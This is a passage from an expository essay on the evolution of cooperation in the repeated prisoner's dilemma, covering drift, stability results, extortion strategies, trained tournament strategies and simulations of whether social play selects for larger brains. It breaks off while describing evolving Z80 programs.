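Even then, the defectors may not win. They score well against unconditional cooperators, and as these die out, tit-for-tat regains its advantage. In a very large population where each strategy grows at a rate equal to its score minus the average score, a few defectors take over for good only if always cooperate has drifted above 8/9 of the population. If it has reached 80%, the defectors climb to nearly 80% and then decline, leaving almost everyone playing tit-for-tat. Before it recovers, tit-for-tat falls to about 15%. In a population of 20, that is three players, who could easily be lost by chance.

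Drift can also lead a population out of defection. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the example of suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its partner. Among players who always defect, it keeps defecting too, so it scores the same as they do. Drift can therefore make it common enough for another strategy to invade, one that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner. Those two opening moves are enough to start suspicious tit-for-tat cooperating. At δ = 0.9, the invader earns 27 points against suspicious tit-for-tat and 8.1 against always defect, while the residents earn 10. The invader spreads once suspicious tit-for-tat makes up about 10% of the population.

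To see how often this happens, García and van Veelen evolved finite automata with no fixed limit on the number of states, at δ = 0.75. Average scores rose and fell repeatedly as cooperation spread and collapsed. Neutral mutants enabled more than 80% of the moves from one equilibrium to another in populations above 500, and all of them in populations of 1,000.

They also made the test for rare mutants exact. An experimenter can add only a limited number of mutants to a population of automata, and might miss one that would do better than the rest. Their program instead calculates the best possible reply to an automaton by working out how much a partner could still earn from each of its states. If that reply earns no more than the automaton earns against itself, no single mutant can do better.

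García and van Veelen argue that smarter players would not escape these cycles, because every strategy has neutral mutants that let other strategies invade. The amount of cooperation over time would then depend mainly on which mutants appear and how often, so the average level of cooperation over a long run is more informative than whether cooperation ever collapses.

### Why no pure strategy is stable

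A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. A pure strategy never chooses its moves at random. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no strategy in the repeated game is both pure and evolutionarily stable, and that this undermined several of Axelrod's conclusions.

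Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate with each other, so how either would respond to a defection doesn't affect their scores. A mutant that differs from tit-for-tat only in that response therefore scores just as well among them. But if a third strategy that defects appears, the mutant and tit-for-tat can score differently, and the mutant may score higher.

Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, illustrates this with tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. It earns the same as tit-for-tat when the two strategies meet, but it spreads if mutation keeps supplying a few suspicious tit-for-tat players. Tit-for-tat takes turns defecting with these players and earns 23.7 points at δ = 0.9. Tit-for-two-tats overlooks their opening defection, so both players cooperate from the second round on, and it earns 27. Suspicious tit-for-tat earns 32 against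 tit-for-two-tats, compared with 26.3 against tit-for-tat. Once tit-for-two-tats players exceed about 65% of the population, suspicious tit-for-tat outscores the residents and stops being rare.

According to Brembs, the proof holds when δ exceeds the smaller of (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S), which is 1/3 at the usual payoffs. Lorberbaum extended it in 1994 to strategies that use chance. The result doesn't contradict Axelrod and Hamilton's calculation that no lone mutant can outscore tit-for-tat, because Boyd and Lorberbaum set a stricter standard, under which even a tie counts as a weakness.

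### What errors change

Errors remove many of these ties. If players sometimes defect by accident, even a fully cooperative population has to respond to defection, so two strategies with different responses no longer score the same. Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable. It must be the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Always defect and a modified version of tit-for-tat both meet this condition.

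In long matches with rare errors, two ordinary tit-for-tat players average only 2.25 points a round, while a player who always cooperates averages almost 3 against tit-for-tat. Selection therefore favours unconditional cooperators, and the population becomes vulnerable to defectors sooner than it would through drift. Win-stay, lose-shift is better protected because it exploits unconditional cooperators.

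*Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* raises the possibility that the earlier result is a mathematical technicality. It assumes that no player can be certain to cooperate or defect, so the probability of each move must lie between a small number e and 1 − e. When e is small enough, exactly three strategies that remember one round are evolutionarily stable: close versions of always defect, win-stay, lose-shift, and a grudging strategy that cooperates only after mutual cooperation.

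When players make errors, cooperation can be stable under some payoffs, but so can defection. Two grudging players stop cooperating after the first error and resume only if both make a mistake in the same round, so over a long match they defect almost all the time. Win-stay, lose-shift players keep cooperating, but at the usual payoffs their strategy narrowly fails to resist always defect. García and van Veelen's automata made no errors, so their claim that cycles are unavoidable is strongest for error-free players.

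### A strategy that guarantees an unequal split

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson found that a player who remembers only one round can force an unequal division of the gains. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) works through their derivation and says the discovery drew much of its attention because tit-for-tat had long been successful and brings about fairness.

Call the players X and Y, and let s_X and s_Y be their average points a round in a very long match. Press and Dyson showed that X can choose its four probabilities of cooperating so that

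s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P)

whatever Y does. With χ = 3, X's gain over the punishment payoff is always three times Y's. One strategy that achieves this at the usual payoffs cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only X cooperated, 7/26 after only Y cooperated, and 0 after mutual defection.

This works because X's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling over a very long match. The changes from X's move in each round to its probability of cooperating in the next must therefore average zero. X makes each change proportional to its own gain over P minus three times Y's gain over P, so that difference must also average zero, which is the equation above.

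| Outcome of the round | X's gain over P | Y's gain over P | X's gain minus 3 × Y's | Change in X's cooperation | Chance that X cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | −4 | −4/26 | 11/13 |
| Only X cooperates | −1 | 4 | −13 | −13/26 | 1/2 |
| Only Y cooperates | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson called this wider class of strategies "zero-determinant", after the algebra in their proof, and called those with χ above 1 "extortion" strategies. Tit-for-tat also belongs to the class, with χ = 1, so its score ends up level with its partner's in a long match.

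Y can't change the ratio, but it can raise both scores by cooperating. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) notes that Y's best reply to extortion is to cooperate every time, which gives X more than R. With χ = 3, Y gets 1.91 points a round and X gets 3.73. Press and Dyson concluded that an extortioner would dominate any opponent that evolves to raise its own score.

They assume that X stays fixed while Y adapts, as when X is a computer program and Y is a person. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports that a program playing a fixed extortion strategy against people earned more in the long run than a generous one, although an earlier laboratory experiment had seemed to refute the theory.

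### Why extortioners do badly in a population

In an evolving population, a successful extortioner soon has to play against its own descendants. Extortioners never cooperate after mutual defection, so once two of them both defect, they keep defecting and each averages 1 point per round. The scores for χ = 3 in a long match without errors are as follows.

| Partner | Extortioner's score | Partner's score | Partner's score with its own type |
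|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 | 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.36 | 1.45 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Extortioner | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A rare extortioner dies out in a population of win-stay, lose-shift players because it earns 2.36 a round while they earn nearly 3, even though it outscores each of them when they meet. It can invade a population of players that always cooperate, but once extortioners are common, they mostly earn 1 from playing each other, while the remaining cooperators earn 1.91.

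Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, tested a related strategy that fixes its partner's average score at 2. It beat every win-stay, lose-shift player it met, earning about 2.45. Win-stay, lose-shift still drove it to extinction in their calculations, even when the score-fixing strategy started with 90% of the population. They then started simulations of 1,024 players with this strategy and let mutation alter its probabilities. Over about 500 generations, the population evolved into generous cooperators.

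In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that extortion can nevertheless help cooperation get started, though it is not the end point of evolution. Among players who always defect, an extortioner soon settles into mutual defection and earns the same 1 point as they do, so it can spread by drift. A player who always cooperates gets nothing from defectors but 1.91 points from each extortioner, so it can invade once extortioners make up about 52% of the population.

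Turning the equation around produces a more durable strategy. A generous zero-determinant player measures both scores from R instead of P:

s_X − R = χ(s_Y − R).

With χ = 2, whenever Y falls short of 3 points, X falls short by twice as much. For example, one such strategy earns 0.78 against a player who always defects, while the defector earns 1.89. Under this equation, Y could get more than 3 only if X did too, which is impossible because the two players can't average more than 3 points between them. Y therefore can't do better than by always cooperating.

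Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous strategies resist replacement in all but the smallest populations, and that selection can favour them over any non-cooperative zero-determinant strategy. Population size matters because losing to a partner hurts a strategy only if that partner is a large part of the competition. In a population of two, only outscoring the other player matters, but in a large population a generous player loses a few points to the occasional defector and earns 3 points a round from everyone else.

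*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* makes the stronger claim that CAPRI, a deterministic strategy that bases each move on the previous three rounds, resists replacement in populations of any size. This result is for a game with no fixed end and no discounting of later rounds. In this literature, resisting replacement means that selection doesn't favour any mutant over the common strategy, though mutants that score the same can still spread by chance.

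### When payoffs or partners can change

All of these results come from games with fixed payoffs. In *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (2014), Stewart and Plotkin let the payoffs evolve along with the strategies. Cooperation quickly became common when only strategies evolved, but when payoffs evolved too, both the cost of cooperating and the benefit to the partner grew, and defection took over even though the reward for mutual cooperation kept rising. The loss of cooperation often lowered the population's average fitness.

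The threshold for tit-for-tat helps explain how a larger reward can accompany less cooperation. Suppose cooperating costs a player c points and gives the partner b, so mutual cooperation gives each player a reward of b − c. Tit-for-tat then withstands always defect when δ is at least c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the reward is 2 and the threshold is 1/3. With b = 10 and c = 7, the reward rises to 3 and the threshold to 0.7. At δ = 0.6, tit-for-tat would therefore withstand always defect only under the first set of payoffs, even though the second offers a larger reward.

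Cooperation is also vulnerable when players can leave their partners. Brembs describes a model by Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar in which a "free rider" always defects and moves on as soon as its partner stops cooperating. The payoffs are T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. If finding a new partner takes three rounds, cooperators can resist free riders only if partnerships last more than three rounds on average. If it takes one round or less, cooperators can't resist them however long partnerships last. A simulation that forces players to stay together therefore gives retaliation an advantage it may not have when players can leave.

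### Strategies trained against the whole field

In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained new strategies against more than 170 opponents from the Axelrod library, the open-source collection also used to rerun Axelrod's second tournament. The new strategies included lookup tables, finite automata, small neural networks and other kinds of player. Most of the training was evolutionary, although the title mentions only reinforcement learning. By default, it ran for 500 generations with a population of 40 candidates. In each generation, the 10 candidates with the highest average scores against the opponents survived, and altered versions of them filled the other 30 places.

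The researchers then held a 200-round tournament among 176 strategies and repeated it 50,000 times. Trained strategies took the top 11 places, and tit-for-tat never won.

| Strategy | Median rank order | Average points a round |
|---|---|---|
| Trained lookup table | 1 | 2.955 |
| Trained automaton, 16 states | 3 | 2.952 |
| Trained memory-one strategy | 10 | 2.901 |
| Best hand-written strategy | 12 | 2.857 |

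The winning lookup table based each move on its partner's first two moves and both players' last two. On average, it outscored its opponent in only about 48 of its 175 matches. Always defect did so in about 162 but didn't reach the top 15 on points.

The leading strategies were all nice in Axelrod's sense, but quick to punish partners who defected. Harper and colleagues suggest that this niceness may reflect the training opponents, since several of them defect for the rest of the match after one or two defections. A player learning against such opponents loses many points by defecting to test them.

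The ranking changed when each move had a 5% chance of going wrong. The top lookup table dropped out of the first 15. DBS, a hand-written program designed to distinguish accidents from deliberate defections, came first, followed by two strategies trained with errors. But DBS did not win when the error rate was 1%.

These tournaments are a weak test of how the trained strategies handle unfamiliar opponents, because the strategies met many of the same programs in training. A few opponents, including DBS, were new to most of them. The tournaments also didn't test whether a strategy can take over a population or avoid being displaced from one. A more recent strategy, described in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, bases each move on the previous two rounds and reportedly does well both in pairwise games and in evolving populations with many other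 strategies.

### Strategies that recognise their own kind

Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, tested 164 library strategies in small populations. They used the Moran process, in which the computer repeatedly copies one player, chosen with odds proportional to its score, and removes another at random. There was no mutation, so each run continued until one strategy filled the population. For every pair of strategies, in populations of 2 to 14, they measured how often a strategy took over when it started with a single player, and how often it resisted a single newcomer when it started with all the other players.

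They also trained three automata, TF1, TF2 and TF3, to take over populations in which each started with half the places. Two of them evolved what the researchers call a handshake, an opening sequence that identifies copies of the same strategy. TF1 cooperates twice and then defects, and if its partner does the same, both then cooperate. TF2's handshake is one cooperation followed by two defections. The researchers had not programmed these sequences or directly rewarded recognition.

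A handshake loses few points in a population where every player uses it. In a 200-round match, two TF1 players lose 2 points each by defecting together in round three and still earn 598. An outsider that cooperates in round three reveals that it isn't TF1, and if TF1 defects from then on, a tit-for-tat outsider earns only about 200. But TF1 loses many points when it is a rare newcomer, because it forfeits cooperation with almost every player it meets.

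The rankings below are out of 164. Collective Strategy is a hand-written program with a similar handshake.

| Strategy | As invader, population of 2 | As invader, population of 14 | As resister, population of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Strategy | 1 | 23 | 1 |
| TF1 | 7 | 46 | 2 |
| TF2 | 9 | 30 | 3 |
| TF3, no handshake | 14 | 16 | 13 |
| Generous zero-determinant | 112 | 70 | 68 |
| Always defect | 2 | 101 | 102 |
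| Extortioner | 16 | 145 | 117 |

In populations of 14, thirteen TF1 players resisted a single newcomer 99.7% of the time on average. The best invader was the 16-state automaton that Harper and colleagues had trained for high scores. A single copy of it took over the population in 21% of cases, while a mutant with no advantage would be expected to do so in 7%. The rankings also support the theoretical work on extortion, since the extortioner did well in a population of two and badly in larger ones, while the generous strategy did better as populations grew.

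TF3 was trained with a 1% error rate and evolved no handshake. Knight, Harper and colleagues suspect that errors make handshakes unreliable, since one wrong move in the opening can make a copy look like an outsider. This is a guess, because only one strategy was trained with errors, and it used a smaller automaton. Imitation could also undermine handshakes. Adami and Hintze had already worked out that zero-determinant players that recognise and cooperate with each other could displace defectors once they exceeded 20% of a population. They expected the advantage to be brief, because opponents would evolve to defeat the recognition.

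Handshakes don't prevent neutral drift either. A mutant could play TF1's opening and then cooperate unconditionally. It would score the same as TF1 among TF1 players. If it became common, a second mutant could play the same opening and then exploit the unconditional cooperators. The Moran experiments could not detect this, because each run contained only two strategies and no mutation.

The two 2017 studies partly support Axelrod's advice to be nice, meaning not to defect first. Niceness helped strategies score well in the error-free tournament and spread from small numbers in all but the smallest populations. But the strategies that best defended a population they already controlled did defect first, though only briefly, and then refused to cooperate with outsiders. Players in a population can therefore cooperate almost perfectly with each other even if they would defect against nearly anyone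 else.

Simple strategies did worse, though by less than the rankings suggest. A trained strategy that used only four probabilities and remembered only one round outscored every hand-written program in the error-free tournament, and finished 0.05 points a round behind the winner. Most of its lead over tit-for-tat came from training against the opponents it would face, an advantage that a strategy loses when the opponents change.

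## Measuring whether social play selects for intelligence

The trained strategies that beat tit-for-tat had more memory than it did, and there was no penalty for the extra memory. A human brain, by contrast, makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy, so selection should shrink it unless the extra thinking leads to enough additional offspring to make up for the energy used. According to the social intelligence hypothesis, it does so mainly by helping animals deal with other members of their own species. We can use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to check whether this could work.

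### The hypothesis

In *The social function of intellect*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (1976) asked why apes can solve difficult problems in the laboratory when they seem to face few of them in the wild. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains did little except eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees fish for termites with probes, but they learn the technique by trial and error or by copying others, which takes less reasoning than inventing it.

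Humphrey argued that the hard problems were social, because another chimpanzee, unlike a termite mound, may change its tactics in response to what a chimpanzee does. Each animal has to predict how others will react while its own behaviour changes what they do, and Humphrey compared this to chess. The opponents also belong to the same breeding population, so if outwitting them brings more offspring, the next generation faces cleverer opponents and the standard keeps rising. He expected this "ratchet" to stop when social disputes took up too much of the time animals needed to find food.

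Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten later developed the idea by emphasising "Machiavellian" skills such as deception, manipulation and forming alliances. Robin Dunbar instead emphasised the difficulty of holding a large group together, and found that primates with a relatively large neocortex, the brain's outer layer, tend to live in larger groups. Simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma test the narrower idea that deciding how to treat individual partners can favour a larger brain.

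Humphrey knew his hypothesis needed testing. It predicts that species with more complex societies are more intelligent, but he thought most of the evidence was anecdotal, and wolves and orangutans looked like exceptions. He suggested giving animals a programmed "social robot" as a partner, whereas in the later simulations both partners are programs.

### What a simulation has to include

To test the hypothesis, a simulation has to let players inherit different amounts of cognitive capacity and lower their fitness for having more of it. Any benefit from intelligence has to come from playing better, because rewarding intelligence directly would assume the answer. Axelrod's genetic algorithm fixed memory at three rounds, and Lindgren's model let memory grow without a fitness penalty.

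McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, met all of these conditions by evolving small neural networks. Each network receives two numbers, its own payoff and its partner's payoff in the previous round. It passes them to "cognitive" nodes, which do the computing. A cognitive node can also have a "context" node attached, which stores the cognitive node's last value and feeds it back in the next round. If a and b are the two payoffs, the value of a cognitive node in round t is

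hₜ = σ(w₁a + w₂b + v·hₜ₋₁ − k),

where the function σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, w₁, w₂ and v are inherited weights, and k is the node's inherited threshold. Without a context node, the term v·hₜ₋₁ is missing. With one, traces of earlier rounds carry forward, although the network keeps no list of moves. The network then combines the values of its cognitive nodes in the same way to get its probability of cooperating.

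A network with no nodes of either kind repeats its inherited first move, so it always cooperates or always defects. One cognitive node is enough for an approximate tit-for-tat, because a player's own payoff is high whenever its partner has cooperated. Win-stay, lose-shift needs at least two, because it has to cooperate after the payoff pairs (6, 6) and (2, 2) and defect after (1, 7) and (7, 1). The two pairs in each set add up to (8, 8), so no single weighted sum of the payoffs can score both pairs in the first set above both pairs in the second.

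| Setting | McNally and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|
| Population | 50 networks, each playing all the others |
| Largest network | 10 cognitive nodes and 10 context nodes |
| Prisoner's dilemma payoffs | T = 7, R = 6, P = 2, S = 1 |
| Fitness | Average payoff per round, minus a charge that depends on the number of nodes |
| Length | 50,000 generations |
| Runs | 10 for each game |

Mutation could add or remove nodes as well as change the weights. Networks that respond to their partners make more mistakes than those that don't, because the squashing function never quite reaches 0 or 1 and a network that has to switch between cooperating and defecting is less able to stay near either extreme. Responsive networks are therefore at a disadvantage both because of their nodes and because of their errors.

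The payoffs, on the other hand, favor reciprocators. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 5. Tit-for-tat therefore needs a continuation probability of only 1/5 to withstand players who always defect, compared with 1/2 at the usual payoffs. For win-stay, lose-shift, the threshold falls from 1 to 1/4.

### How to measure selection for intelligence

McNally and colleagues measured intelligence by the number of nodes in a network. In each generation, they calculated the covariance between fitness and intelligence, which is positive when networks with more nodes tend to have higher fitness. Dividing this covariance by average fitness gives the expected change in the average number of nodes from one generation to the next, before mutation.

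To see how this measure behaves in a simplified case, suppose that a population of 50 contains only one-node tit-for-tat players and zero-node players who always defect. They play ten-round matches with the payoffs above, no errors and, for now, no penalty for nodes.

| Tit-for-tat players out of 50 | Their points a round | Defectors' points a round | Covariance of fitness and nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
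| 2 | 1.98 | 2.02 | −0.001 |
| 5 | 2.23 | 2.05 | 0.017 |
| 25 | 3.91 | 2.26 | 0.41 |
| 45 | 5.58 | 2.46 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 6 | – | 0 |

The node gives a net benefit only once there are enough reciprocators to cooperate with. The covariance falls again near the end, even though the tit-for-tat players' lead is still growing, because few players without the node are left to compare with them. The measure therefore depends on both how much a node helps and how varied the population is.

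A fitness penalty for each node makes full cooperation less secure. Without the penalty, unconditional cooperators can spread among error-free tit-for-tat players only by drift. With it, selection favours unconditional cooperators if they use fewer nodes than tit-for-tat players, and the population becomes vulnerable to defectors sooner.

### When selection favoured larger networks

Cooperation rose and fell in a similar way in the simulations. Responsive networks spread first, networks that always cooperated followed, and then defectors or harsher responsive networks invaded. Selection for intelligence was strongest while cooperation was rising from zero, the level expected when the game is played only once. It was weaker while cooperation was falling back towards zero, because mostly defectors were taking over then, which need no nodes.

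More intelligent populations were not more cooperative on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rank correlation between average intelligence and the rate of cooperation was −0.23. But the rate of cooperation varied more in populations with more nodes and reached higher levels. Responsive players can cooperate selectively with others who cooperate, which lets cooperation rise further, but they can also exploit partners who are too trusting.

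The effect of reciprocators on selection for intelligence depended on how much players already cooperated. The table gives the correlation between the share of players using each type of strategy and the strength of this selection.

| Type of strategy | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation below 50% | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation at 50% or above |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to tit-for-tat | −0.09 | 0.55 |
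| Similar to win-stay, lose-shift | −0.05 | 0.32 |

When cooperation was rare, selection for intelligence instead rose with the share of players whose closest simple strategy was always defect (0.11). The researchers attribute this to networks that defected most of the time but still responded to their partners. Classifying players only by their closest simple strategy would wrongly label these networks unconditional defectors. As cooperation spread, these "mean" networks gave way to kinder ones.

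The researchers also examined individual networks and found that many remembered more than one round. Some reciprocators retaliated only after two or more defections. Some networks similar to win-stay, lose-shift switched to constant defection against partners who almost always defected. Others were "false cooperators", which cooperated at first and then defected, sometimes cooperating once more after many defections.

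A cheat can exploit this kind of tolerance. If a player retaliates only after two defections in a row, a partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating never provokes it, and averages 6.5 points a round instead of the 6 it would get by always cooperating. Against ordinary tit-for-tat, the same behaviour averages only 4 points, so an exploiter needs some way to tell which strategy it is facing. McNally and colleagues call the result a Machiavellian arms race, in which complex strategies select for other complex strategies that can outwit them.

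### The snowdrift game

The researchers repeated the experiment with the snowdrift game, named after two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would prefer the other to dig, but would rather dig alone than stay stuck. S is therefore higher than P, so the best response to a defector is to cooperate. The payoffs were T = 8, R = 5, S = 2 and P = 1.

Some cooperation survives in the snowdrift game even without repetition. In a population of 50 where no agent plays against itself, unconditional cooperators and defectors score the same when 11.5 agents, or 23%, cooperate. The researchers use this figure as the level of cooperation in the one-shot game. Selection for intelligence was strongest when cooperation was just above this level.

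Reciprocators had an easier start here because they could always find someone to cooperate with. Across all levels of cooperation, selection for intelligence rose with the share of players similar to tit-for-tat (0.20) and to win-stay, lose-shift (0.24). Selection could also favour larger networks when cooperation fell, since harsher responsive strategies as well as plain defectors could cause the fall.

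Greater intelligence was associated with slightly more cooperation in the snowdrift game, but the correlation, 0.0089, is too small to matter. It is statistically significant because there were half a million generations of data. Neighbouring generations also resemble each other, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent generations would.

The rate of cooperation may be a poor measure of success in this version of the game. At these payoffs, 2R equals T + S, so two players who take turns digging each average 5 points a round, the same as two who always dig together. Yet the players who take turns cooperate only half as often.

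### How far the result reaches

Trinity College Dublin's press release, *Scientists show how social interaction and teamwork lead to human intelligence* (2012), announced that scientists had "discovered proof" that cooperation can drive the evolution of larger brains. The paper claims "mechanistic support", which is more accurate. It shows that the benefits of a larger neural network can outweigh its disadvantages in a certain kind of game, but whether human brains evolved this way depends on which problems our ancestors faced. McNally was more careful in Scientific American's *Cooperative Neural Networks Suggest How Intelligence Evolved*, where he said the move to more cooperative societies "could have been" what drove the evolution of our brains.

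The number of nodes is also a loose measure of intelligence. It limits what a network can do, but a network can have nodes that it uses badly or not at all. McNally and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the potential for complex behaviour, and note that comparisons of brain size between species have the same weakness. Because the networks reproduce asexually, a useless node can also spread if it happens to be in a network with good weights.

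Selection can favour extra nodes while cooperation is rising and remove them later in the cycle, so a peak in selection doesn't mean that networks kept growing. Both games were social, so the experiment didn't test whether finding food or making tools would have selected for larger networks just as strongly.

The paper makes the useful prediction that players don't need to keep track of who cooperates if close kinship alone makes unconditional cooperation advantageous. This could help explain why some of the most cooperative animals, such as ants and bees, have small brains. Cooperation between non-relatives seems to matter more among humans and other intelligent species, but this alone doesn't show whether cooperation led to intelligence or the reverse.

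### Other models of brain evolution

Two-player games may be the wrong ones for studying selection for intelligence if our ancestors gained more from acting in groups. In *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, Gavrilets (2015) modelled groups whose members share a reward whether or not they helped to earn it. Each member inherits a level of effort and an ability to collaborate, α. When all n members make the same effort x, the group achieves n^α·x. Eight members who each contribute 1 unit achieve about 2.8 units at α = 0.5, 8 at α = 1 and 22.6 at α = 1.5.

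Gavrilets compared groups that faced nature, as in hunting, with groups that competed against each other. Against nature, collaborative ability usually failed to evolve unless it was already fairly high, because when nobody makes much effort, being able to combine efforts helps little and everyone is tempted to let others do the work. Between groups, even a small advantage over the neighbours helps, so selection favoured the ability under a much wider range of conditions.

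However, if each unit of collaborative ability above a starting level reduces fitness by a share s, the ability evolves in contests between groups of n members only when s is below ln(n)/(n − 1). This limit is about 0.30 for groups of eight, and in his simulations the ability rose at s = 0.2 but not at 0.4. For groups of twelve the limit is about 0.23, so the ability evolves less easily in larger groups.

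Gavrilets concluded that humans probably first evolved the ability to collaborate in conflicts between groups and later used it for hunting. But his model assumes that this ability makes groups more effective, whereas in McNally and colleagues' model the value of extra nodes depends on how the agents play. His result is better evidence about which contests would favor the ability than about how a brain would produce it.

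Other models give social life a smaller role. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, based their model on the metabolic costs of a brain. According to the news report *How human brains became so big* (2018), harder ecological problems made brains expand in this model, while social demands did not produce brains of human size. Cooperation was associated with smaller brains, probably because individuals could rely on their partners and spend less energy on their own brains.

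This seems to contradict McNally's simulation, but partners play different roles in the two models. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the brain has to work out how to respond to its partner. In the metabolic model, a partner can also help with problems the brain would otherwise have to solve alone. Real partners both pose problems and help solve them, so the overall effect of cooperation depends on how much of each they do.

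González-Forero attributed the unusual size of the human brain to a combination of difficult ecology and culture (skills that people learn from others). Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, also give learning a central role in brain expansion. Learning from others is social, but it doesn't require outwitting them, so evidence for culture is not necessarily evidence for a Machiavellian arms race.

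*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) describes a later model in which brains grew without direct selection for size. The model reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives). Brain size increased because it was genetically linked to the number of ovarian follicles at a late stage of development. The link appeared when individuals faced a challenging ecology and, seemingly, culture that built up over generations. Measuring the covariance between fitness and brain size can't distinguish this from direct selection, because a trait inherited along with a useful one also covaries with fitness.

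### What primate brains suggest

Comparisons between living species have not settled the argument. In 2017, Alex DeCasien, James Higham and Scott Williams compared 144 primate species in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. After they allowed for body size and shared ancestry, diet predicted brain size, but several measures of social life did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. DeCasien still thought that foraging, social structure and cognition had probably evolved together, according to the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017).

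*Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) disputed the result using a different statistical method. The usual method assumes that brains adapt immediately when a species changes its diet or social system. If they adapt slowly, a species that recently switched from fruit to leaves may still have a fruit-eater's brain. The study therefore reconstructed how long each lineage had lived under its present conditions.

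Their best model for 128 species included diet and mating system, which together with group size explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain. The largest well-supported increase in brain size accompanied a shift from females living separately within a male's range to groups where both sexes have several mates. Over the 73 million years of the primate family tree, the model predicts brains about three times as large under the second system as under the first. A diet of leaves was associated with smaller brains, possibly because digesting leaves requires a large gut that uses a lot of energy.

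Group size had a slight negative effect. Doubling it would reduce brain size by about 2.7% over the same period, and this effect seems to come entirely from lemurs and their close relatives. This is a problem for the version of the hypothesis based on group size, but less so for one based on complicated relationships. The estimates for diet are also uncertain. Switching to a diet of leaves in groups where both sexes have several mates changed the predicted trend by −0.67 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.54.

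Other analyses find some role for both explanations. *Why big brains?* found that brain size in primates was linked most consistently to ecology, but also to two measures of social life. In carnivores, it was linked mainly to ecology. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* found that the answer can depend on which part of the brain is measured. Population density, used as a proxy for social demands, was about as strongly related to the size of one frontal region as daily travel distance was. It was much more weakly related to the size of the whole brain, and its relation to the size of a second frontal region was not statistically significant.

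A social effect concentrated in particular brain regions may not show up in total brain size. None of these measures records how often animals face something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so even a clear link with group living wouldn't show that reciprocity caused the link. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, suggest turning the competing hypotheses into models that predict brain and body sizes over evolution and development, then choosing between them by how well they fit the data. Models of reciprocity would have to make the same kind of predictions before they could be compared with the other hypotheses in this way.

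### Inferring what a partner intends

The networks that stopped cooperating with near-constant defectors were already making crude inferences about their partners. Agents can also be built to estimate a partner's goals or strategy explicitly. To see why this can be useful, suppose a partner is equally likely to be a reciprocator or a defector, and either type makes the wrong move 5% of the time. A player that has cooperated so far then sees its partner defect.

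| What the partner has done | Chance that it is a reciprocator |
|---|---|
| Defected in the first round | 5% |
| Cooperated three times, then defected | 99.7% |

Tit-for-tat retaliates in both cases. A player that tracks the probabilities would give up on the first partner but forgive the second, whose defection was almost certainly a mistake. The tournament program DBS makes a similar distinction.

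In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave agents a more general ability to infer motives. Their agent cares about its partner's payoff to the extent that it believes the partner cares about others in the same way. It updates this belief as it watches the partner play, and in evolutionary competition it did better than standard fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. This result suggests that an agent benefits from being able to understand its partner. But the researchers designed the inference procedure themselves, so the result doesn't show that repeated play would build this ability from simpler parts, which is harder to demonstrate.

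### Programs that pay for every instruction

Kleiman-Weiner also worked on *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026), which starts from much simpler parts. The population began as 16,384 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of code for the Z80, a simple processor from the 1970s. The programs had no built-in way to reproduce, so they had to evolve code that copied itself over a partner's code. Each instruction used one unit of energy, and each program received 24 units before every encounter.

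One of the available instructions steals energy from the partner. The thief keeps only 80% of what the partner loses, and the rest disappears. If each program spends 11 units copying itself and a theft takes 16, the changes in energy form a prisoner's dilemma:

| Change in a program's energy | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program doesn't steal | 13 | −3 |
| Program steals | 25.8 | 9.8 |

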